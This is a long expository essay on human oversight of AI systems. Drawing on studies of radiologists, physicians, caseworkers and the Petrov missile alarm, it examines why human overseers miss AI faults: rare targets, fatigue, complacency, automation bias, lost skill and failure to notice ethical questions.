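Rare faults call for a high criterion, meaning strong evidence before an output is judged faulty, and people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is known as the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a simulated baggage search run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. The effect differs from the loss of vigilance that makes people miss brief signals during a long watch, because the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on.

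Radiologists also seem to miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

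The false-alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a criterion (c) of about 0.16 and −0.28. The change in criterion fits the explanation Evans and colleagues favour, that people demand more evidence when targets are rare. With only 50 cancers, the difference in sensitivity may be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. A fairer test was impractical, since radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

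A higher criterion is not necessarily a mistake, because only about 0.3 per cent of women screened at the hospital had cancer. By the formula for β*, a criterion of 0.16 would be right if missing a cancer were roughly 270 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The radiologists were too reluctant to flag cases only if the true ratio is higher than that, and the experiment could not determine whether it is.

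Some of the misses may have other causes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Lowering a searcher's criterion would not help if she never looked at the relevant part of the image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some settings people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button.

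None of these experiments involved people checking an AI's work, but they suggest a problem for AI overseers. If developers reduced the faults in the worked example from 20 in a thousand to two, then with a d' of 1.5 and the same costs, the best criterion would rise to about 2.6, and the overseer would catch only 3 per cent of the remaining faults.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offered people rewards for finding targets. Larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect. If overseers behave the same way, telling them that a system is high-risk will only partly make up for the rarity of its faults.

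Searchers' tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues report that showing searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and that forcing them to wait before responding did not eliminate the effect. Adding extra images with known targets, followed by feedback, worked better. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the extra images raised their hit rate without raising false alarms. In a later experiment, the benefit was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the extra images. An overseer who practised on misread transcripts might therefore get little better at noticing an invented reference. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tested in earlier work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those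 bursts did raise false alarms.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Overall accuracy may not show where an overseer has set her criterion, so a hospital that compares overseers only by accuracy can miss differences in the errors they make. Suppose two overseers, both with a d' of 1.5 but with criteria of 0.5 and −0.5, each check 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones. Each judges about 149 outputs correctly, but the first misses 40 faults and raises 11 false alarms, while the second misses 11 faults and raises 40 false alarms.

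Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that the design of an AI tool can shift people's criterion in this way. They gave 290 people 16-word puzzles and asked whether each contained a particular theme. One group worked without AI. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

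Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than the group without AI did, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as the group without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, although their participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

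Lowering people's criterion is not always harmful, although the paper calls this shift a "hidden bias". Without AI, people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. In a criminal investigation, where saying "present" might mean accusing somebody, the same shift could do serious harm.

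The criterion in this experiment also measures how readily people say "present" in the puzzle, not how readily they reject the AI's answers. Someone who says "present" too readily will accept more of the AI's false "present" answers but also reject more of its false "absent" answers. To learn how a design affects oversight, researchers would have to count a hit only when someone flags a wrong recommendation.

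### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors that an overseer should detect. Whether an output is accurate usually depends on a fact, such as whether a patient has a haemorrhage, but somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can judge an output unfair. The same flag can be a hit by one standard and a false alarm by another, so an overseer's sensitivity (d') to unfairness depends on the standard chosen.

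Jakob and colleagues dealt with this by teaching participants the standard. Before reviewing any cases, participants had to predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly from the scores. An overseer at work may never be taught a standard, and her colleague may apply a different one.

Expectations about who suffers discrimination also affect the criterion. Participants were quicker to suspect bias when the panel denied a rise to a woman or granted one to a man. In a second study, some participants saw a panel that favoured women instead. The tendency nearly disappeared in that group but did not reverse, which suggests that they learned from the cases but kept some of their earlier expectations. Overseers might therefore be slower to notice when an AI system disadvantages a group they do not expect to face discrimination.

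Even an agreed standard may not help an overseer if the case under review lacks the evidence needed to apply it. Jakob and colleagues give the example of a civil servant who is unfriendly to an immigrant. A witness cannot tell whether this is discrimination without knowing how the civil servant treats other people. An overseer who reviews rejected applicants one at a time has the same difficulty, because every rejection may look defensible even if the system rejects one group too often.

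The hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier shows how much the number of cases matters. Suppose the system invites 30% of women and 40% of men in the long run, and an overseer has to distinguish it from a system that invites both groups at the same rate. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, but with ten people in each group, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 21 points. The overseer's d' is therefore about 10/21, or 0.5, which is little better than guessing. With 1,000 people in each group, chance moves the gap by only about 2 points and d' rises to about 4.7, so an equally skilled overseer would hardly ever be wrong.

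For this reason, Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, in which someone examines data from days or weeks of decisions. Software could give some of that information to the person who handles individual cases. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts users to potentially unfair outputs so that they know which ones to check. With experience, users might learn to predict where the system will be unfair.

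*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect bias at scale than physicians who treat patients under time pressure. A physician who suspects a pattern of bias can still report it to the hospital or developer, which can check it against thousands of cases she has never seen.

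## How reliance, fatigue and lost practice weaken detection

An overseer's ability to spot faults changes over time. She may tire during a shift (the vigilance decrement), check less often once a system has proved reliable (complacency), give its output more weight than her own evidence (automation bias), or lose skills she no longer practises (deskilling). All four lead to missed faults, but a rest break that helps a tired overseer will not restore lost skills.

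### The vigilance decrement

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch over long periods because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours, one small step per second. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half-hour, and observers had to press a key each time. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

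An overseer whose detection declines in this way may have become less sensitive to faults, or she may now demand stronger evidence before responding. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone who watches a fast stream of AI outputs for one that looks wrong is in a similar position. A caseworker who approves every decision faces less of this risk, because each case stays on her screen until she deals with it, though she can still get tired.

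### Complacency

People also miss an automated system's failures when they are rested but busy with something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this with a simplified flight simulation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). The 24 participants kept a target centred by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and step in when the system failed to correct one.

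For half of the participants, the system corrected a constant share of malfunctions, 87.5 per cent for some and 56 per cent for others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught about 33 per cent of the constant system's failures and about 82 per cent of the changeable system's. The average failure rate was the same in both halves, so the difference probably came from how predictable the system was. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and monitored a constant system well.

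The participants seem to have shifted their attention from the gauges to the manual tasks. Many overseers work under similar conditions, with a system that behaves consistently and other work to do. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a gauge is nearly always right, a sensible person checks it only occasionally, and she will miss some failures even if she checks as often as she should. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the person checked with how often the risk justified checking.

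### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the overseer fails to act on a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that both experts and novices make these errors. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same problem with attention. An overseer may never look at the contradictory evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

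The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, reports an error rate of around 55 per cent for professional pilots in such situations, even when the information that would have revealed the fault was available. The article does not name the flight-simulator studies behind the figure.

People may defer to human advice as readily as to AI advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI advice, but neither group followed it less. Both groups diagnosed far more accurately with correct advice than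 with wrong advice. Because every doctor received advice on every case, the experiment cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

About 28 per cent of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28 per cent gave the right diagnosis both times. Gaube and colleagues call the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical". But if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about 25 per cent would have fallen into each group. Each radiologist saw only two such cases, so the results are only weak evidence that some resist wrong advice better than others.

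Expertise may even bring its own risk. The Transmitter describes a comparison in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool. Six readers are a small group, but the result suggests that a hospital cannot avoid automation bias just by choosing its best readers as overseers.

### Physicians and a failing AI

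In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published an experiment on what happens when a reliable medical AI starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also mismatched the sound and its visual display, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

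Half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half, in a form of cognitive forcing, had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Their first answers also showed how well people did without help.

Across both groups, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The unassisted answers did not get significantly worse, so harder cases do not explain the fall. Only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5 per cent reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

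The early decline would have been hard to notice. Participants were not told the correct diagnosis, so they had to infer the AI's errors from their own disagreements with it. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would disagree with it on about 3 of the first ten cases, 4 or 5 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 7 or 8 of the last ten. One or two extra disagreements could easily be chance. The change in the last ten should have been noticeable, yet most participants did not report a change even when asked.

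Cognitive forcing, which made participants answer alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not help. In the last block, these participants were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it does not establish that forcing did harm. Every recommendation in that block was false, and participants gave up correct answers they had already written down to follow the AI.

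Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. In the forcing group, people's confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. This explanation is tentative because the researchers explored it after seeing the data.

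The participants also corrected many of the AI's mistakes, overriding 58 per cent of its recommendations in the block where it was always wrong. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block, scoring 81 per cent to its 90, but more accurate in each of the last three. In those three blocks, oversight succeeded if the benchmark is improving on the AI alone, but failed if the benchmark is doing no worse than unassisted humans, who were more accurate still.

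Final-year medical students made up 38 per cent of the participants and experienced physicians only 23 per cent, though accounting for experience did not change the conclusions. The AI's performance also collapsed within 40 cases. Real systems may deteriorate over months or in only some groups of patients, which could make the change harder to detect. However, physicians at work have other information about a patient that might expose an error. The researchers also asked participants to diagnose patients, not to look for malfunctions, and a person assigned to look for them might notice more.

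### Learning from results

A physician who judges heart sounds doesn't learn from them afterwards whether she was right. In other work, overseers see the outcome and could learn from it that the system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way. They recruited 105 doctors for one experiment and 118 for another through an online platform. The doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

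In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 points. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | True effectiveness | Doctors' rating |
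|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 89% | 50 | 70 |
| 1, less sensitive | 56% | 50 | 51 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 78% | 0 | 68 |
| 2, less sensitive | 37% | 0 | 47 |

The doctors' own treatment choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 48 per cent of the others, solely because fewer of the others get the drug. To notice this, a doctor has to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recover at the same rate. In the second experiment, she has to compare treated with untreated patients, but the average doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge the drug's effect with any precision.

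The evidence was available, but the label discouraged doctors from collecting it. The same can happen to an overseer who follows an AI's advice to reject certain applicants and so never learns how they would have done. In the first experiment, the labels led each doctor to withhold a useful drug from about 13 "less sensitive" patients, six or seven of whom would have recovered with it.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have assumed someone had already validated the AI, as they often can with a system at work. The task also gave them no medical history or other information to check the label against. The doctors' stated attitudes to AI made no significant difference, so an employer could not have used those attitudes to identify the doctors most likely to go along with the labels.

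### Decisions without a right answer

When both options are reasonable, an overseer can defer to an AI without making a measurable error. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They asked 50 professionals trained in causal analysis to evaluate an advice programme for farms with the help of an AI coding agent, and to recommend whether to expand or end it. The participants had to make four methodological decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A hidden coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent had to argue for that option honestly and without falsifying data.

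Participants chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, its preference determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, people would have made the same choice either way, and the agent's side matched that choice by chance half the time.

The agent's side had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. When participants explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

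Even participants who had already taken a position changed sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial. But in 77 per cent of decisions, the agent presented its side before the participant had taken one, and in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

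The trial measured deference rather than missed faults, and a busy analyst might reasonably accept a sound suggestion when both options are defensible. KIberblick also notes that the participants were new to the subject of farming, that the trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and that the researchers explicitly told the agent to take sides. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had begun.

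This deference matters most when an organisation counts a signature as an independent opinion. When it was not told to favour a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten analysts in different departments each accepted its suggestions, a manager might take their agreement as strong evidence, although much of that agreement would come from the agent.

### Loss of skill through disuse

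Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Operators who only monitor an automatic process get little practice in controlling it by hand. But they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that an automated plant's first operators still draw on what they learned running it manually, but later operators never had that training.

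The World Economic Forum article uses the same reasoning to argue that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The reasoning is plausible, but it has much less direct evidence from AI-assisted work than its popularity suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, from Poland.

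In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the Polish researchers Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that introduced a program for spotting these growths. After that, the doctors worked with or without the program depending on the date. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the program was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 performed without it in the three months afterwards. That would be 60 fewer patients in every thousand with an adenoma found.

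Even with the program switched on, the rate afterwards was 25.3 per cent, below the original rate without AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such programs. If doctors in a trial become worse on the days without AI, results on the days with AI look better by comparison.

The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, during the second period, which let the centres take many more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not adjust for all other differences between the patients. They had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether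 the doctors hurried. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

Even if AI caused the decline, it may reflect complacency rather than "deskilling". These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have become used to help and searched less carefully, even on days without the program. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

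A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the program. Without it their rate was 36.3 per cent, not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers accounted for differences between patients.

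Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish doctors' detection declined because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The two studies also counted different kinds of growths, and the difference between their results for experienced doctors could be due to chance. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show a modest lasting change. Neither study followed doctors through years of continuous AI use or included doctors trained with AI from the start, so neither tests Bainbridge's concern about the next generation.

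### When following the AI is right

Relying on an AI is a mistake only if the overseer could have done better without it. Suppose that in a yes-or-no decision the AI is right with probability a and the overseer with probability h, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If the AI is right 96 per cent of the time and the overseer 75 per cent, the AI is right in about 89 per cent of their disagreements. An overseer with no other information should therefore follow the AI when they disagree, and an experimenter who showed her only its rare errors would wrongly conclude that she was too trusting. Following the AI becomes harmful once it is less accurate than she is. If its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, for example, it is right in only 25 per cent of their disagreements.

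In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants relied on the AI too little. They would have scored 90 per cent by always following it, nine points more than they did. From the second block on, after the AI had failed, they relied on it too much. Most would have done better to judge the sounds themselves, but few noticed that the AI had changed. A general warning against automation bias could have reduced the later over-reliance only by making the earlier under-reliance worse. Participants needed up-to-date information about the AI's accuracy.

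*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), an earlier analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, shows the same pattern across many tasks. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as most oversight does. When humans were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a human tended to make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

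Their 2026 analysis of generative AI no longer found a gain when the human was the stronger partner. The two analyses cover different systems and tasks, so the different results do not prove that people have become worse at judging when to rely on AI. Still, the 2026 result makes it unsafe to assume that an overseer who is better than the system at its task will know when to overrule it.

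## Recognising when a case calls for restraint or ethical reflection

An overseer who corrects every factual error can still allow harm, because an accurate output may be the wrong thing to act on. Suppose an AI tool correctly gives a student 4 out of 10 for an exam, and students who score below 5 must repeat the year. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who talks to a struggling student and learns that the student has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home. The mark is still right, but the teacher now has a reason to offer more time or a different kind of exam before the student has to repeat the year.

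Teachers themselves raise cases that call for restraint or ethical reflection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) invited Greek teachers to comment at the end of an experiment on AI grading, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* One asked how to grade a child who "will be married off at 12" if she has to repeat the year. Of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, three in four were about moral matters, such as a student's circumstances, and the rest were about technical limits.

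Courts face a similar problem. A risk score may correctly estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, but the judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that better predictions may not lead to better decisions, because a score could make officials pay more attention to risk and less to other values.

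An overseer finds a factual error by comparing the output with the evidence. To notice an ethical question, she also has to think about how people will use the output, who will bear the consequences, and what the file leaves out. For example, exam answers don't show a student's duties at home.

### From noticing to acting

The psychologist James Rest, in *Moral Development* (1986), divided moral behaviour into four components. Suppose that a benefits office uses an AI tool to find overpayments. The tool correctly finds that a widow has received €3,000 too much and drafts a letter demanding the money within 14 days. A caseworker reviews each letter before it goes out. To treat the widow well, the caseworker needs:

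- **Sensitivity.** She notices that the demand could cost the widow her home, and that she herself could do something about it.
- **Judgement.** She works out what would be right, for example repayment in instalments, bearing in mind fairness to other claimants.
- **Motivation.** She puts this ahead of competing aims, such as clearing her queue by five o'clock.
- **Character.** She has the persistence and skill to carry it through when her manager objects.

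Ethical sensitivity can fail even when the other components are strong. A caseworker with excellent judgement, commitment and courage will still send the letter if it never occurs to her that there is anything to decide. Rest did not claim that the components always occur in this order. Weak character can also produce weak sensitivity. For instance, a caseworker who fears her manager may avoid looking closely at cases that would bring her into conflict with him.

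Rest's components overlap with three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Sensitivity and judgement contribute to epistemic access, motivation resembles fitting intentions, and character resembles self-control. The fourth condition, causal power, has no counterpart in Rest's model because he was describing what goes on in a person, not what her employer lets her do.

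### Why people fail to notice

Thomas Jones, a management scholar, argued in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991) that whether people notice an ethical issue depends partly on the issue itself. He called the relevant property "moral intensity" and divided it into six components.

| Part of moral intensity | An issue is more intense when |
|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | the total harm or benefit is larger |
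| Social consensus | more people agree that the act is wrong |
| Probability of effect | the harm is more likely to happen |
| Temporal immediacy | the harm comes sooner |
| Proximity | the decision-maker feels closer to the people affected |
| Concentration of effect | the same total harm falls on fewer people |

Jones illustrated concentration with a change in a warranty. Denying ten people claims of $10,000 each is more intense than denying 10,000 people claims of $10 each, although both total $100,000. He expected people to recognise intense issues as ethical more often. In 2005, Michael O'Fallon and Kenneth Butterfield reviewed later studies and found the most consistent support for the effects of magnitude and social consensus.

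Many harms from AI systems would score low on this list. If a benefits tool underpays 10,000 people by €10 a month, the total harm is large, but an overseer who reviews the cases one at a time sees only a stranger losing €10 a month. Legal risk classes are based on severity and probability, which correspond to only two of Jones's six parts. A system can therefore be classed as high-risk while most of its cases seem trivial to the overseer.

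Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick put more of the blame on how people describe a decision to themselves. They argued in *Ethical Fading* (2004) that people can lose sight of the ethical side of a decision, and so serve their own interests while still believing that they are behaving well. Euphemisms make this more likely, as when an office calls the widow's letter "recovery action". Routine also makes it more likely, because each decision looks much like the last one. People can also blame a convenient cause, for example by saying "the system decided".

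In experiments the two had published earlier, in 1999, participants played managers who had agreed to reduce their factories' emissions. Those who faced a weak penalty for breaking the agreement tended to treat the choice as a business decision, and they kept to the agreement less than participants who faced no penalty. A weakly enforced duty to oversee an AI system might similarly lead people to treat oversight as paperwork, though the experiments did not involve AI or professional overseers.

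Ethical fading differs from complacency, where a caseworker does not read the letter properly. When the ethical question has faded from view, a caseworker may still read every word, check the sum and find it correct.

### Three kinds of restraint

Once somebody has noticed a problem, the right response is often restraint. One form of restraint is to stop the system or refuse to act on its output, as when the caseworker holds back the widow's letter. A stop button is meant for this form of restraint, which requires authority and a willingness to cause delay.

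Another form of restraint, which Xie and Cullen stress, is declining to ask the system for something harmful. They distinguish this ability from ordinary AI literacy, which in their view teaches people to work with existing systems but not to question or redirect them. They want people to pause, examine their own motives and ask whether using AI in a given place would weaken human judgement or social trust. Usually the person making the request needs this ability. An overseer who sees only the finished output may have no chance to object until the harm is under way.

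An overseer also shows restraint when she leaves a sound output alone. A teacher may feel that a correct mark from an AI system is too high because the student is rude in class, but she should leave it unchanged. This kind of restraint gets less attention because it leaves no trace, but an unnecessary override can harm somebody as much as a missed error.

These forms can conflict. If an employer urges overseers to step in more often, they will probably stop more harmful outputs but also overturn more sound ones, just as a lower criterion in signal detection raises both hits and false alarms.

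### Stanislav Petrov and the missile alarm

The best-known example of an overseer's restraint comes from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow for satellites designed to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

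In later interviews, Petrov described several cues. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The alert had passed through the system's many verification steps suspiciously fast. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because any missiles would still have been too far away for it to detect. He also said he had never been certain and had put the odds at about even.

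The alarm may have been more likely to be false than he thought. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would then be 100 times as likely to be false as true. If one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds rise to 2,500 to 1. These figures are invented, and the tension of 1983 made an attack more likely than usual, but they show why "highest reliability" could mislead. Even after a strong signal, an attack can remain unlikely if attacks are rare enough, and the rating apparently took no account of how rare they are.

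Petrov's case supports the idea that a formal alert level cannot replace judgement, but it is weak evidence that human judgement is dependable. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too. An officer who tossed a coin would have had an even chance of being right. People remember the case because it ended well, so it is a poor sample of how officers behave.

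It is also unclear how much Petrov's decision affected the outcome. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a nuclear launch required confirmation from several systems, so his superiors might have held back even if he had reported an attack. Petrov believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported one. If he was right, it mattered who was on duty, but those colleagues never faced the decision. His working conditions also mattered, because by his account no rule limited how long he could think before reporting.

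The case is also less about ethics than its fame suggests, because Petrov's main achievement was correctly suspecting that the alarm was false. His question would have been purely ethical if he had known the missiles were real and had to decide whether to pass on a warning that could lead to retaliation.

### The argument that noticing matters

Xie and Cullen's thesis, that the quality of oversight depends partly on recognising moments for restraint, rests on reasoning that can be laid out in steps:

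1. Rules cannot foresee every case.
2. In a case that the rules did not foresee, somebody has to notice that it needs attention.
3. People differ in how well they notice such cases.
4. Therefore, the quality of oversight varies with this ability.

People who write rules can hardly foresee every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about toy cars. Lawmakers can cover unforeseen cases with general clauses, such as the AI Act's duty to suspend a high-risk system that seems to present a serious risk, but a person still has to recognise when such a clause applies.

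How much this matters depends on how common and how serious such cases are. If they make up one case in 10,000, a large difference in how often overseers notice them will hardly change an overseer's total number of errors, but it could greatly change the total harm if those cases are much more serious than the rest. Xie and Cullen don't estimate how common or how serious they are.

It is also true that somebody has to notice, but that person need not be the overseer. The widow can call the office and explain that she can't pay. An auditor may find that the letters often lead to evictions. After the first such case, the office can require caseworkers to ask about hardship before demanding money, so the next caseworker will need less insight. Whether the overseer notices matters most when the people affected cannot speak up in time or do not know that an AI system had a part in the decision.

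People appear to differ in ethical sensitivity, and researchers have built tests to measure it. But the argument favours overseers' capacity over their working conditions only if these differences come from the people themselves. Jones's account implies that the same caseworker will notice some issues and miss others, depending on their intensity. Tenbrunsel and Messick's account implies that an office's language can make the same issue easier or harder to see. If a caseworker notices hardship when she has ten letters to review but misses it when she has a hundred, her workload explains the difference.

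The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that noticing leads to better action. Let n be the probability that an overseer notices an ethically serious case. Let j, m and k be the probabilities that she then judges it correctly, prioritises it and manages to act, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability of a good response is n × j × m × k.

Suppose one caseworker notices 40 per cent of such cases and another notices 80 per cent. If j, m and k are all 0.9, the first responds well to about 29 per cent of the cases and the second to about 58 per cent. If the software makes it almost impossible to hold back a letter, so that k falls to 0.1, those figures drop to about 3 and 6 per cent. The second caseworker still does twice as well, but giving the first a working "hold" button would help the public more than doubling the share of cases she notices.

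A caseworker who sees hardship in every file would notice every serious case but also delay every letter, so noticing them all does not prove ability either. Where the overseer is the person best placed to notice a case and has the power to act, the quality of oversight should rise with her ability to pick out the cases that need attention. This argument does not show whether that ability matters more than the risk class or the working conditions.

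### Whose judgement enters the decision

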